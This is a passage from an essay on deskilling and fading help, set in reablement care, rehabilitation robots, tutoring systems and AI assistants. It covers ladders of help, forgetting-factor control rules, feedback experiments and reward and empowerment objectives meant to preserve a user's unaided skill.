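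Jang and colleagues don't claim that relying on others is always better. Support can make someone vulnerable to other people's schedules and attitudes. They also chose papers for their rich discussion of these tensions, so the review can't show how many disabled people prefer each arrangement. But their question improves on a simple count of tasks, and a good reablement service could accept it, provided the service was willing to arrange lasting help for someone who had considered the alternative and chosen help.

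The man with pneumonia may choose to have someone dress him because two months of being dressed by others have convinced him that he can't dress himself. Refusing to help him until he tries would be paternalistic, because staff would be overriding his choice for his own good. But they can offer him a chance to find out what he can do before he decides.

### Endorsed reliance

Most people who use an AI assistant want some tasks done for them. Someone who asks for a hotel address in Japanese characters probably doesn't want a lesson in Japanese. An assistant that turned every request into practice would be tiresome, and people would soon switch to another.

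Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

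Endorsed reliance is reliance that a person would approve of on reflection. Reflection matters because people may want something now that they would later regret. At five o'clock, with invoices waiting, the bookkeeper wants the formula. Later, with time to think, she might be glad to have had it, or she might wish she had learned the function when she first needed it.

For her Sunday judgment to be useful, she would need some idea of how likely she is to lose the skill, how hard it would be to get back, and when she might have to work without the assistant. Researchers can't yet tell her much about the first two, at least for a skill she has had for years, so her endorsement may be sincere but still based on a guess.

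OpenAI puts more weight on the user's own decisions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior, including how models respect users' freedom. In an announcement about the Spec, OpenAI writes that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and work to understand users' goals. Most of the guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override. These principles would let the bookkeeper choose whether to learn the task or hand it over, but they don't specify what the assistant should do when she hasn't thought about that choice.

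Both companies describe what they want their models to do, but these descriptions are not evidence that the models do it or that users keep more of their abilities as a result.

### Asking, inferring and setting a default

The assistant could ask each time, "Do you want the formula, or would you like to work it out together?" This respects her choice and takes a few seconds, but by the tenth formula she would be tired of the question and click whichever answer made it go away. She would also be answering when the quick option is most tempting. Asking only once, when she signed up, would repeat the mistake of setting goals on the day someone leaves hospital. She wouldn't yet know what she would use the assistant for, and, like the Norwegians, she might change her mind later.

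The assistant can also infer what she wants from the context. If she mentions an accounting exam next month, she probably needs to be able to write formulas herself. If she says the invoices must go out in ten minutes, she probably wants the answer. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

An assistant can misjudge which abilities a user wants to keep when the clues have more than one explanation. A teacher preparing an answer sheet may type the same question as a student avoiding homework. Past behaviour is also a poor guide, because someone who always asks for finished formulas might be happy with that or might have drifted into it. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she wants to learn, she may never find out why it has become so slow to give answers. Such paternalism would be particularly annoying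 because she couldn't object to a decision she didn't know about.

The developer could instead set a default, such as giving the answer with a short explanation, and let users change it. A default is predictable, and people in a hurry don't have to choose anything. But many people never change their settings, so the developer ends up deciding for them. The same default must also serve both experts and trainees who have never written a formula. The developer may also have its own interests, as a government does when it funds reablement. A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to prefer a default that keeps them coming back.

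No experiment described so far compares these methods over months of ordinary use, so any recommendation rests mainly on reasoning. A sensible way to combine them would be for the assistant to do the task by default, because most people asked for that, and to offer to teach when there are clear signs that the ability matters, such as an exam or a new job. It should make the offer openly, accept a refusal, and bring it up again only if something changes.

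### Four cases

The first example is a woman who can't dress herself two weeks after a stroke and says she would rather have a worker do it. Much of the recovery from a stroke usually happens in the first few months, so stopping practice now could limit her recovery more than stopping a year later. She may also be exhausted or depressed. Staff should help her today, tell her plainly why the timing matters, and ask again soon. If she then says she wants to save her strength for learning to walk, that is the kind of reason that makes reliance endorsed. Staff might also tell her about one-handed dressing techniques, which could change her answer.

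The test is harder to apply to a man with advancing dementia who has always cooked for his family. He may no longer be able to weigh up what he would lose by stopping. His family could ask what he would have wanted ten years ago, but he might have been horrified then by the kitchen he is happy in now. His present wishes count as well. Dividing up the task helps, because cooking includes choosing the meal, peeling the carrots and managing a hot stove. Someone else could take over the stove, or a device could switch it off, while he goes on peeling carrots with others. He will probably need more help in six months, so the family will have to revisit the decision.

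A programmer who has an assistant write routine code is an easier case. She has written hundreds of similar functions, finds them dull, and would rather spend the time designing the program. On reflection she would very likely approve of handing them over. She might lose some fluency, but she can accept that, much as people accept being slower at long division. The answer changes if she is a trainee, since Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learning a new library with AI understood less of it afterwards. It also changes if her employer relies on her to find faults in the code before it runs. She can still let the assistant write the code, but she needs to be able to tell when it is wrong.

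The hardest case is a doctor who checks an AI system's reading of scans. She might be happy to rely on the system because it is fast and usually right and she has many patients to get through, so in her own judgment the reliance may pass the test. But the hospital has told patients that a doctor checks every scan. If she has come to agree with the system automatically, they are getting only the system's opinion when they think they are also getting a doctor's. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how much skill experienced doctors lose by working with AI, but even a doctor who has kept all her skill provides no check if she doesn't use it.

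Her approval isn't enough, because other people bear the risk. Patients would also have to endorse the arrangement, knowing how it works. They might well do so if the system were more accurate than any doctor. Anthropic accepts that people can depend on a source they can't check, such as an encyclopedia, as long as it is reliable and their trust would change if it became unreliable. Their trust can change in this way only if somebody can notice when the system starts making mistakes. If the hospital wants this doctor to do that, keeping her judgment is part of her job, whether or not she would otherwise choose to keep it. If she can no longer do it, the hospital should find another check and stop telling patients that she can catch the system's mistakes.

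## Deciding how much help to give and when to withdraw it

Once someone has chosen to keep an ability, a helper still has to decide how much to help now and whether to help less later. Care workers do this by moving between levels of help, from waiting to doing the whole task. Engineers have built a similar rule into rehabilitation robots, where the effects of a wrong rule are easier to measure.

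### The ladder of help

Suppose a woman of 79 has come home after a fall. Her wrist is weak, she has become forgetful, and she wants to make her own tea again. If she stops in front of an empty kettle, a reablement worker could respond at any of these levels:

| Level | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Waiting | Stands back and gives her time |
| Verbal cue | Asks "What comes next?" or says "Fill the kettle" |
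| Demonstration | Points to the tap or mimes filling the kettle |
| Partial physical help | Supports the kettle while she holds it under the tap |
| Doing the task | Fills the kettle |

A guide for physiotherapists, *A framework for rehabilitation for older adults living with dementia*, gives nearly the same order but divides physical help into more levels. Not every level suits every person. For example, some people with Alzheimer's disease have trouble imitating gestures, so a demonstration may not help them.

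Verbal cues vary in how much they tell the person. Carparelli, Oyebode and Riley (2025), in *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care*, interviewed 30 people caring for a partner with dementia. Some left tablets where their partner would see them instead of telling their partner to take them, and some preferred questions to instructions. A question leaves more of the thinking to the person than an instruction does, but someone who has lost track of the steps may need to be told the next one.

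The worker can start with a little help or a lot. *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools*, which is about children, describes both methods. In least-to-most prompting, the helper starts with the smallest prompt and adds more only if the person doesn't manage. In most-to-least prompting, the helper starts with a lot of help and reduces it each time the person manages. Starting with a little help shows what the person can already do, while starting with a lot prevents mistakes, which matters more when a mistake could injure someone, such as when pouring boiling water.

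Fading means withdrawing help in planned stages as the person improves. A course for care staff in California, *Strategies for Successful Teaching*, teaches them to find out how much help the person usually needs with a step, then give slightly less. If someone needs a hand on theirs to grasp a cup, the helper moves to a very light touch, then to hands that hover nearby, then to a gesture, and finally gives no help.

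Helpers also need to know when to increase help again. *When minimal assistance is not enough* (Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of occupational therapists working with people who had brain injuries. The therapists gave more direct help when they saw a safety risk, or when the person became distressed, stopped making progress or asked for it.

Yaddaden and colleagues themselves analysed videos of 40 older adults who had to shop and cook a hot meal for guests with 20 dollars. Twenty-eight made at least one critical error, such as crossing a road without looking, and 31 got verbal help. Thirteen reached a point where the therapist had to step in much more directly. Six of those 13 had no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, so a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to how much help someone will need. (The study records what therapists did. It doesn't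 test whether people did better later because of it.)

A worker shouldn't go through the levels of help one at a time when someone is stepping into traffic. For less urgent mistakes, NHS Fife's *Guidance for skill development* sensibly advises workers to let a person doing laundry from written instructions carry on, and to speak up if safety or the finished washing is at risk.

### Making tea over several visits

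On the first visit, the worker waits and watches. The woman fills the kettle to the top and can't lift it, so they lift it together. She switches it on without help, but forgets the teabag until the worker mentions it. She can't pour safely, so the worker pours. She has needed four different levels of help, so the worker records each step separately. If the record said only that she "needs help with tea", the next worker would do all of it.

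By the fourth visit she half-fills the kettle and lifts it herself. Instead of saying "Now the teabag," the worker now asks what comes next, waiting longer each day before asking. They also try a kettle tipper, a frame that holds the kettle while she tilts it, and the worker keeps a hand on the frame.

She sleeps badly before the seventh visit, forgets the teabag twice and is close to tears. The worker goes back to telling her each step and pours the water, but doesn't treat that morning as the new starting point. The next day they try the same level of help as on the fourth visit. The dementia framework advises physiotherapists to learn how the need for cues changes with the task, the person's mood and the time of day, which takes more than one observation.

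On the tenth visit, the worker stands in the doorway while the woman makes tea, using the kettle tipper and following the steps on a card on the cupboard. On the thirteenth, she is already drinking her tea when the worker arrives. This is the best evidence so far that she can make it alone, because on every earlier visit she might have been relying on the worker's presence.

She keeps the tipper and the card. She can't make tea safely without the tipper, but she will have it every day and it doesn't bother her, so there is little reason to phase it out.

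### Planning the end

Reablement workers know from the start that their visits will stop. SCIE's *Reablement* (2020), a British guide for carers and families, describes regular reviews throughout the service, which can end early if the person reaches all their goals. If the person looks likely to need care afterwards, the assessor should start arranging it near the beginning, and equipment should be in place before the last visit. Staff should tell the family how long the support will last, so nobody feels abandoned when it stops.

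Some evidence suggests that ending help badly can do harm. In the 1970s, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents could decide when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew in advance when the student would come, some got visits at random, and some got no visits. When the study ended after about two months, the residents who could control or predict the visits were doing better than the rest.

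Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back 24, 30 and 42 months later and reported the results in *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978). The residents who had benefited from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed fairly stable.

Losing a visitor can't be the whole explanation, since residents who got random visits lost theirs too. The loss may have been worse for residents who had learned to plan around or control the visits. Each group had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have greatly affected the result. The students provided company, not help with tasks, so the study doesn't show that gradually withdrawing help with tea is dangerous. But it is a reason to consider what else a helper's visits provide and what will replace it. A different nursing home experiment, meant to give residents more choice and responsibility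 in daily life, still seemed to benefit them 18 months later, perhaps because they could go on making choices without the researchers.

People may also not realise that support is ending. *Conditions for Feasibility of a Multicomponent Intervention to Reduce Social Isolation* reports interviews with volunteers who had visited isolated older people. One volunteer said the man they visited "thought we would meet again". Several felt they had abandoned someone. They recommended planning both the practical and emotional sides of the ending, and adding visits if the person hadn't reached their goals.

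### The same rule in a robot

Some rehabilitation robots hold a patient's arm or leg and help it through a movement. Engineers call the aim "assist-as-needed", which means giving only as much help as the patient needs to complete the movement. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe a family of rules that adjust the help after each attempt, roughly like this:

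next help = *f* × current help + *g* × error

The error is how far the movement fell short, and *g* sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The "forgetting factor", *f*, is the share of the current help that carries over to the next attempt.

Suppose help starts at 1.0, *f* is 0.8, *g* is 0.5, and the patient's errors shrink steadily. The first calculation is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00.

| Attempt | Error | Next help if *f* = 0.8 | Next help if *f* = 1 |
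|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.50 |

The patient improves identically in both columns. With *f* = 1, every error adds help and nothing reduces it, so a patient who makes no more errors will still get 1.5 units of help a year later. With *f* = 0.8, each perfect attempt cuts the help by a fifth.

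However, help won't reach zero if the patient keeps making small errors. If the error stays constant, help settles at *g* × error / (1 − *f*), which here is 2.5 times the error. A patient who is always off by 0.1 will keep getting 0.25 units of help.

### Why patients slacken

The errors in the table are those the patient makes with the robot's help. If the robot is holding up most of the arm's weight, the hand may reach its target whether the patient works hard or barely tries. If the patient eases off a little and the error stays at zero, a robot with *f* = 1 keeps its help the same. If easing off causes an error, the robot adds help to correct it. The patient can therefore keep doing less while the movement looks just as good.

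Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report that people with spinal cord injuries used 60 per cent less energy when a fairly stiff robot helped them walk than when therapists helped by hand. They also describe people recovering from a stroke who let an adaptive robot take over much of the work of lifting their arm. When engineers added a forgetting factor, which gradually reduces the robot's help, these patients put in more effort and their errors grew only slightly.

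These results show that patients worked less, but not that they recovered less. The idea that robots could reduce recovery in this way is therefore a hypothesis, which Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer call the "slacking hypothesis". They also found little evidence on which kinds of robot control lead to better recovery.

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) tested whether how quickly help fades affects learning. Ten healthy people walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed one leg upwards at each step, making them step too high. They had to learn to resist the push, and the robot could help by cancelling part of it.

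The researchers worked out the helping rule by asking what would keep this total as small as possible:

½ × (error)² + ½ × λ × (help)²

Here λ sets the penalty on the robot's help. The robot should cancel every error if there is no penalty, but let people make mistakes if the penalty is large. The solution is a rule like the one above, with a forgetting factor that depends on how people learn. People also tend to reduce their effort when they are making no errors, and in earlier experiments their forgetting factor was 0.76 on average. As long as λ is above zero, the robot's factor is lower than the person's (about 0.4 with the published averages), so the robot reduces its help faster than the person reduces their effort.

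In the first test, the robot's help fell but never reached zero, because foot height naturally varies from step to step and the robot kept responding to this variation. The researchers then made the robot ignore errors within each person's normal range, and its help faded to zero for all ten people. When the push stopped without warning, they kept correcting for it about as strongly as they had after learning without help, which showed that they had learned to resist it.

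In the last test, the researchers set the robot's factor to 0.90, above the human average. For the four people who tried this version, the robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the push. These people learned much less, although the robot was programmed to keep reducing its help. So even a helper that is withdrawing its help can do so too slowly.

The experiment by Emken and colleagues tested four healthy people on a treadmill, a situation very different from that of a woman relearning to make tea. The participants learned within minutes something that may take rehabilitation patients months. Emken and colleagues describe the experiment as at best a starting point for rehabilitation.

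A forgetting factor may also not be enough if the robot measures only errors. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) gave three control programs the same artificial input, in which the user's contribution to the movement dropped to 45 per cent. An ordinary program estimated the person's share of the work at 0.60, one with a forgetting factor estimated 0.54, and their own program, which tracks the person's effort separately, estimated 0.28. A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and the study didn't test patients' recovery. But with any helper, good results can hide a fall in the person's effort, so it is worth recording how much of the work the person did as well as how it turned out.

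### The assistance dilemma

Teachers face the same problem. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named it the "assistance dilemma" in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007), a paper about computer programs that teach subjects such as algebra. If a tutor gives too little help, a student can spend twenty minutes on a wrong idea, learn little, and come to dislike algebra. If it gives too much, the student finishes the problem without doing the thinking the problem was meant to teach.

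The right amount of help depends on the student and the step, and it changes as the student learns. Struggle is useful when the student has some chance of overcoming it. A stroke patient quoted by Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer argued for help by asking, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" But Emken and colleagues point out that the walkers in their study may have learned more slowly with help than without it. They suggest that a robot might speed up learning by making errors larger, if the errors are safe and not too discouraging.

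### Hints, partial solutions and answers

Suppose the bookkeeper has an exam next month and has asked her AI assistant to help her learn spreadsheet formulas. If she just wanted the formula, the assistant should give it to her. She needs the total of all unpaid invoices past their due date. The amounts are in column C, the due dates are in column D, and column E contains "No" for every unpaid invoice.

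As a hint, the assistant could tell her that the SUMIFS function adds up only the rows that meet her conditions, and ask what her conditions are. A partial solution could be `=SUMIFS(C:C, E:E, "No")`, which totals the unpaid invoices and leaves her to add the due-date condition. The full answer is `=SUMIFS(C:C, E:E, "No", D:D, "<"&TODAY())`.

The assistant should offer less help when she has shown that she can do more without it. The most convincing sign would be her writing a formula for a different problem a week later, such as finding invoices due in the next seven days, before the assistant suggests anything. Finishing a formula after a hint shows only that she can do it with a hint, and pasting in a formula the assistant wrote shows almost nothing about her ability.

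An assistant has good reason to offer more help when a user fails twice with the same misunderstanding, is obviously frustrated, or has a deadline. A missing bracket isn't a good reason, because everyone who writes formulas leaves one out sometimes. Emken's robot similarly had to disregard normal variation in people's steps before its help could fade.

The assistant could also copy the forgetting factor by starting each new problem slightly below the level that worked last time. If she needed a partial solution on Monday, she would get a hint on Thursday, and the partial solution again if the hint didn't help. This is an analogy, and the robot experiments don't show that it would work in a conversation. (A developer might instead train the assistant to choose the level for itself.)

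A care worker also has better information than the assistant. The worker can watch the woman reach for the teabag, but the assistant has only what the bookkeeper types or pastes into the chat. It may have no memory of Monday's conversation, and the bookkeeper's perfect formula on Thursday may have come from a colleague.

### Telling people how they have used AI

An assistant can also let the user choose the level of help and tell her what her choices mean for her practice. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this with 704 people in Britain (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). Each person practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without AI. One group also practised without an assistant. The other four groups practised with one that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

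Two of these groups got feedback after every problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but didn't tell them to ask for less help. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

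| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the answer to a given problem (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00). About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with feedback alone (38 per cent) as with neither feedback nor points (39 per cent). But people who had asked for one answer asked for the next one 56 per cent of the time with feedback, compared with 70 per cent without it.

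People who got feedback also did better on the final test than AI users who didn't (odds ratio 1.51), but the confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.33 just includes 1, the value for no effect. Maier and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The two feedback groups together averaged about 66 per cent on fractions, practically the same as the group that had practised without AI. The result was similar for the Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints.

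There was also little harm to prevent. People who had only the assistant scored slightly lower than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer may have been enough to deter many people. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit just by designing the assistant not to volunteer the full answer to someone who is trying to learn.

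The points had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores. People used the assistant on fewer problems, but they still mostly asked it for the answer. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the feedback would still make a difference after a month, or whether people would have stopped reading it by then.

### How fading goes wrong

Help that is never reduced is easy to miss because the woman still gets her tea and the bookkeeper's invoices still go out. The sign is that the person's share of the work stays the same or shrinks while the result stays good. For example, the worker may still be pouring on the twelfth visit, though nobody has asked the woman to try since the second. The reason is often lack of time. One person told Carparelli and colleagues that it was quicker and easier to prepare the food than to stand over their partner while he did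 it. A date in the plan for trying each step with less help would at least make somebody ask whether the help is still needed.

If a worker withdraws help too early, mistakes come back and don't get smaller over the next few attempts. The person may also stop doing the task. The woman might say she has gone off tea, or her neighbour might start bringing a flask, and a worker who counts only spills would wrongly think she was managing. SCIE tells families to resist the urge to step in, but also not to stand by while someone struggles. The trials described earlier didn't compare faster and slower withdrawal, so the right pace is still mostly a matter of judgement.

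Hints can irritate experts and slow them down. Guidance that helps a beginner can get in the way of someone who already knows the material, which education researchers call the expertise reversal effect. An expert may correct the hint, use the technical terms before the assistant does, or ask for the formula again in fewer words. But a beginner may be just as annoyed. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more. Irritation is therefore a reason to change the kind of help, but it doesn't show that the user can manage without help.

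Some users keep asking for hints until they get the answer. Studies cited by Maier and colleagues found that students who did this in older tutoring programs tended to learn less. Patients do something similar with robots that start helping when the patient pushes. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer warn that a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the help and then "ride" the robot for the rest of the movement.

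The time between requests is a better sign of this than the number of them. Three hints in half an hour, with an attempt after each, may be good practice, but three in ten seconds amount to a request for the answer. The assistant could require an attempt before each new hint, but people in a hurry will type anything to get the next one. It would usually do better to give the answer, say that it has done the whole problem, and offer a similar one for her to try when she has time.

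## Putting the user's long-run ability into the reward

Even if a developer instructs the assistant to give hints and fade its help, a reward that counts only how each session went may still train it to go back to writing the bookkeeper's formulas for her. To prevent this, the developer has to make the reward depend on her later ability as well.

AI researchers have given little attention to this. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used keywords to search the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025, and found none about deskilling. Those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search misses papers that describe the problem in other words, as research on tutoring often does, but the topic is clearly not a standard part of AI safety work.

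### A small model

Let *s* be the bookkeeper's skill, meaning the chance that she can write a correct formula alone. It lies between 0 and 1. Let *x* be 1 in a session where she gets doing-with help and 0 where she gets doing-for help. After each session her skill changes like this:

next *s* = *s* + *a* × *x* × (1 − *s*) − *d* × (1 − *x*) × *s*

The learning rate *a* is the share of the gap between her skill and perfect skill that she closes by practising once. The decay rate *d* is the share of her skill that she loses when the assistant does the work.

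The reward for ten sessions then has three parts:

reward = (*r*₁ + … + *r*₁₀) − *c* × *m* + *n* × *S*

Here *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ are the chances that each session ends with a correct formula, *c* is the effort a doing-with session takes her, and *m* is the number of such sessions. *S* is her skill after the tenth session, and *n* is the number of later times she will have to manage without help.

The numbers in this example are invented. Her skill starts at 0.60, and in each column she gets the same kind of help ten times. The final skill levels follow from a learning rate of about 0.067 and a decay rate of about 0.040.

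| | Doing-for help | Doing-with help |
|---|---|---|
| Success in each session | 0.95 | 0.80, rising to 0.98 |
| Total over ten sessions | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Skill at the end | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Total plus two later unaided tasks | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| The same, less 0.1 effort per doing-with session | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Total plus five later unaided tasks, less effort | 11.5 | 11.9 |

If the reward counts only the sessions, doing-for help scores 0.6 higher. Each later unaided task is worth 0.4 more to her after doing-with help, so doing-with help scores higher overall if she expects more than 1.5 of those tasks. If the effort of each doing-with session also takes 0.1 off the reward, the ten sessions take off 1.0, and she would have to expect more than four later tasks for doing-with help to score higher.

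The decay rate is the least certain of these numbers, because the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how much experienced people lose by working with AI. If the bookkeeper has written formulas for years and loses nothing, doing-for help leaves her at 0.60 instead of 0.40. The thresholds then double, to three later tasks if effort is not counted and eight if it is.

### How often she will need the skill

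Suppose the bookkeeper will need 100 more formulas and her skill stays at 0.40 or 0.80 throughout. Doing-with help would then be worthwhile if the assistant were unavailable for more than 1.5 per cent of those formulas, or more than 4 per cent if effort is counted.

But her skill will fade if she goes back to having the assistant write everything. At a decay rate of 0.040, the gap between the two columns halves about every 17 sessions, so her ten sessions of practice would help a lot in an outage next week but hardly at all in one next year. With this decay, the 100 later formulas count for only about 25. Doing-with help is then justified only if the assistant is unavailable for at least about 6 per cent of the 100 formulas, or 16 per cent counting effort. Ten sessions of teaching aren't worthwhile if she never practises again. Lack of practice may also partly explain why the benefit in the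 large Norwegian reablement study shrank within a year.

She may also need her skill while the assistant is working, to catch its mistakes. If the assistant is unavailable for one formula in 100 and wrong on one in 20 of the rest, her own skill matters for about 6 per cent of formulas, right at the lower threshold. This assumes that she is as good at spotting a faulty formula as at writing a correct one, and that a mistake she misses does no more harm than a formula she fails to write. If a wrong total could end up in a tax return, each of those occasions should count for more. A doctor who checks an AI system's reading of scans needs their own skill for nearly every scan. For someone who wants a hotel address in Japanese, *n* may be zero.

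In this example, the kind of help is fixed in advance. A real user decides each time whether to ask for the whole answer, and her choice depends partly on how it went last time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, much as above, but the share of tasks a person delegates, *p*, also changes. *p* rises when the AI does better than the person and falls when the AI does worse.

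If *p*, the share of tasks delegated, never changed, skill would settle at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the strength of decay. Someone who delegated half her tasks, with Δ equal to 1, would settle at 0.5. When *p* adapts, almost everyone ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and losing the skill completely. Two people who start out nearly alike can end up at opposite extremes. A better AI makes full delegation more likely, because a learner takes longer to overtake it.

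Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who start out worse than the AI eventually do worse with it than they would have done without it. The proof relies on the strong assumption that anyone who practises without AI approaches perfection and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Many bookkeepers stop improving well before that, and an AI might stay better than them indefinitely. By delegating, they would then lose skill, but their results would not suffer while the AI was available. The model has not been fitted to real users, but it includes a harm that a session-only reward leaves out: a good answer today can make a user less likely to try the next problem herself.

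### Approval now or later

Session approval is appealing largely because it is easy to collect. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is a poor objective when people ask for help with relationships or hard decisions, because what pleases them in the conversation may not serve them later. They consider it reasonable for coding and other productivity tasks, which would include the bookkeeper's formula. In the small model, approval is a reasonable objective for these tasks whenever *n* is close to zero, but a trainee who types the same request as the bookkeeper may have a much larger *n*.

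A developer could instead ask for approval after the consequences are known. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tried this with chatbots that gave advice on purchases such as televisions. Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would have been slow and unfair to the buyers, so another AI model simulated the outcome of each choice, and a simulated customer then rated the advice. They delayed the rating because an immediate one includes the customer's guess about how the purchase will turn out. A chatbot can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating, but it can't change a separately simulated outcome in the same way.

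A loss of skill is harder to notice than a television picture that isn't as sharp as the chatbot promised the customer. The bookkeeper never sees how well she would have written formulas if she had practised, and if she hasn't had to work without the assistant since, she may give it five stars a year later. Simulating the year wouldn't solve this unless the simulator could predict how help changes people's skills, and existing experiments provide little basis for such predictions.

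Later approval has one advantage over a test of skill. If she never wanted to write formulas and is content to rely on the assistant, losing the ability shouldn't lower her rating. A reward for unaided performance alone would penalize that loss even if she endorsed her reliance.

A test of unaided performance, on the other hand, measures *S* directly. Scores with help can't replace it. In the logic puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, people who had asked the AI for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. They had chosen whether to ask, so the difference may not be due to the help. But testing takes the user's time, and a test given straight after a session is weak evidence of how well the user will perform next month.

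### Empowerment

Some researchers want assistants to increase a person's "empowerment", which in this research means the range of outcomes that the person's actions can bring about. The usual definition, from Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, is:

empowerment = the largest possible value of *I*(actions; outcome)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. "Largest possible" means the highest value across all the ways the person might choose between their actions.

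Suppose the bookkeeper's software has four buttons and each reliably produces a different report. She can choose which of the four reports she gets, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four buttons produce the same report, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if each button produces a random report, because her choice of button doesn't affect which one she gets.

This approach is attractive to a developer because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the user wants. It can try to keep many outcomes within her reach and let her choose. This fits the question that Jang and colleagues wanted researchers to ask about disabled people, "Do they get to decide?"

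### The Empower method

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, October 2025) applied this idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

To prepare the training examples, the researchers take a finished program, cut it off at a random point, and have a language model estimate how likely each possible length of the remaining text is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies this condition:

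−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

The threshold η sets how predictable the text has to be. At 0.32, the value in their simulations, the whole continuation needs a probability above about 80 per cent. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the first two have a combined probability of 0.86 and all three 0.77, so the example ends after two words. The researchers then train the assistant to produce only these continuations, which requires no ratings from users.

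Predictability is connected to empowerment because a person's next action can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the action itself. If everyone would type the same closing bracket, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the program, so the assistant may as well do it. But an unpredictable action doesn't necessarily give her much influence either. The name she gives a variable may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet Empower would leave that decision to her as well.

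In simulations, another language model playing the programmer solved more than twice as many of 554 coding problems with one assistant trained this way as with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an ordinary assistant limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. People accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, but they accepted slightly fewer from Empower in total because it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant.

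These people also had a much looser threshold than the simulated programmer. At an η of 4, a continuation needs a probability of only about 6 per cent, so the assistant they liked wrote well past the point where the next step was obvious.

The study can't show how Empower affects skill, because participants worked on the problem alone for 25 minutes at the beginning but the researchers didn't test them without help at the end. The effect may also depend on the user's expertise. An expert loses little by skipping the predictable parts, but someone learning spreadsheets may need to practise them, including details such as the order in which SUMIFS takes its conditions. Similarly, if a care worker let the man with pneumonia choose his shirt and then put it on him, the man would make the only unpredictable decision but get no practice at dressing.

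### Empowerment without the assistant

The four buttons count towards the bookkeeper's empowerment no matter how they work. If the assistant writes the formulas behind all four, she has 2 bits of empowerment while it is running and perhaps none when it isn't. Measuring her empowerment with the assistant present therefore gives almost no information about her skill without it.

A slightly different measure makes this easier to see. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham define a person's power by the goals they could reach:

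power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes she can reach reliably. The list must include at least one goal that is already met, so suppose it contains four different reports plus leaving the books as they are. With the assistant working, each report has a 0.95 chance of success. Without it, the chance is her own skill, either 0.40 or 0.80 from the invented example. (The full definition also gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach, which this calculation ignores.)

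| | After ten doing-for sessions | After ten doing-with sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always works | 2.20 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Assistant fails one time in ten | 2.07 bits | 2.17 bits |
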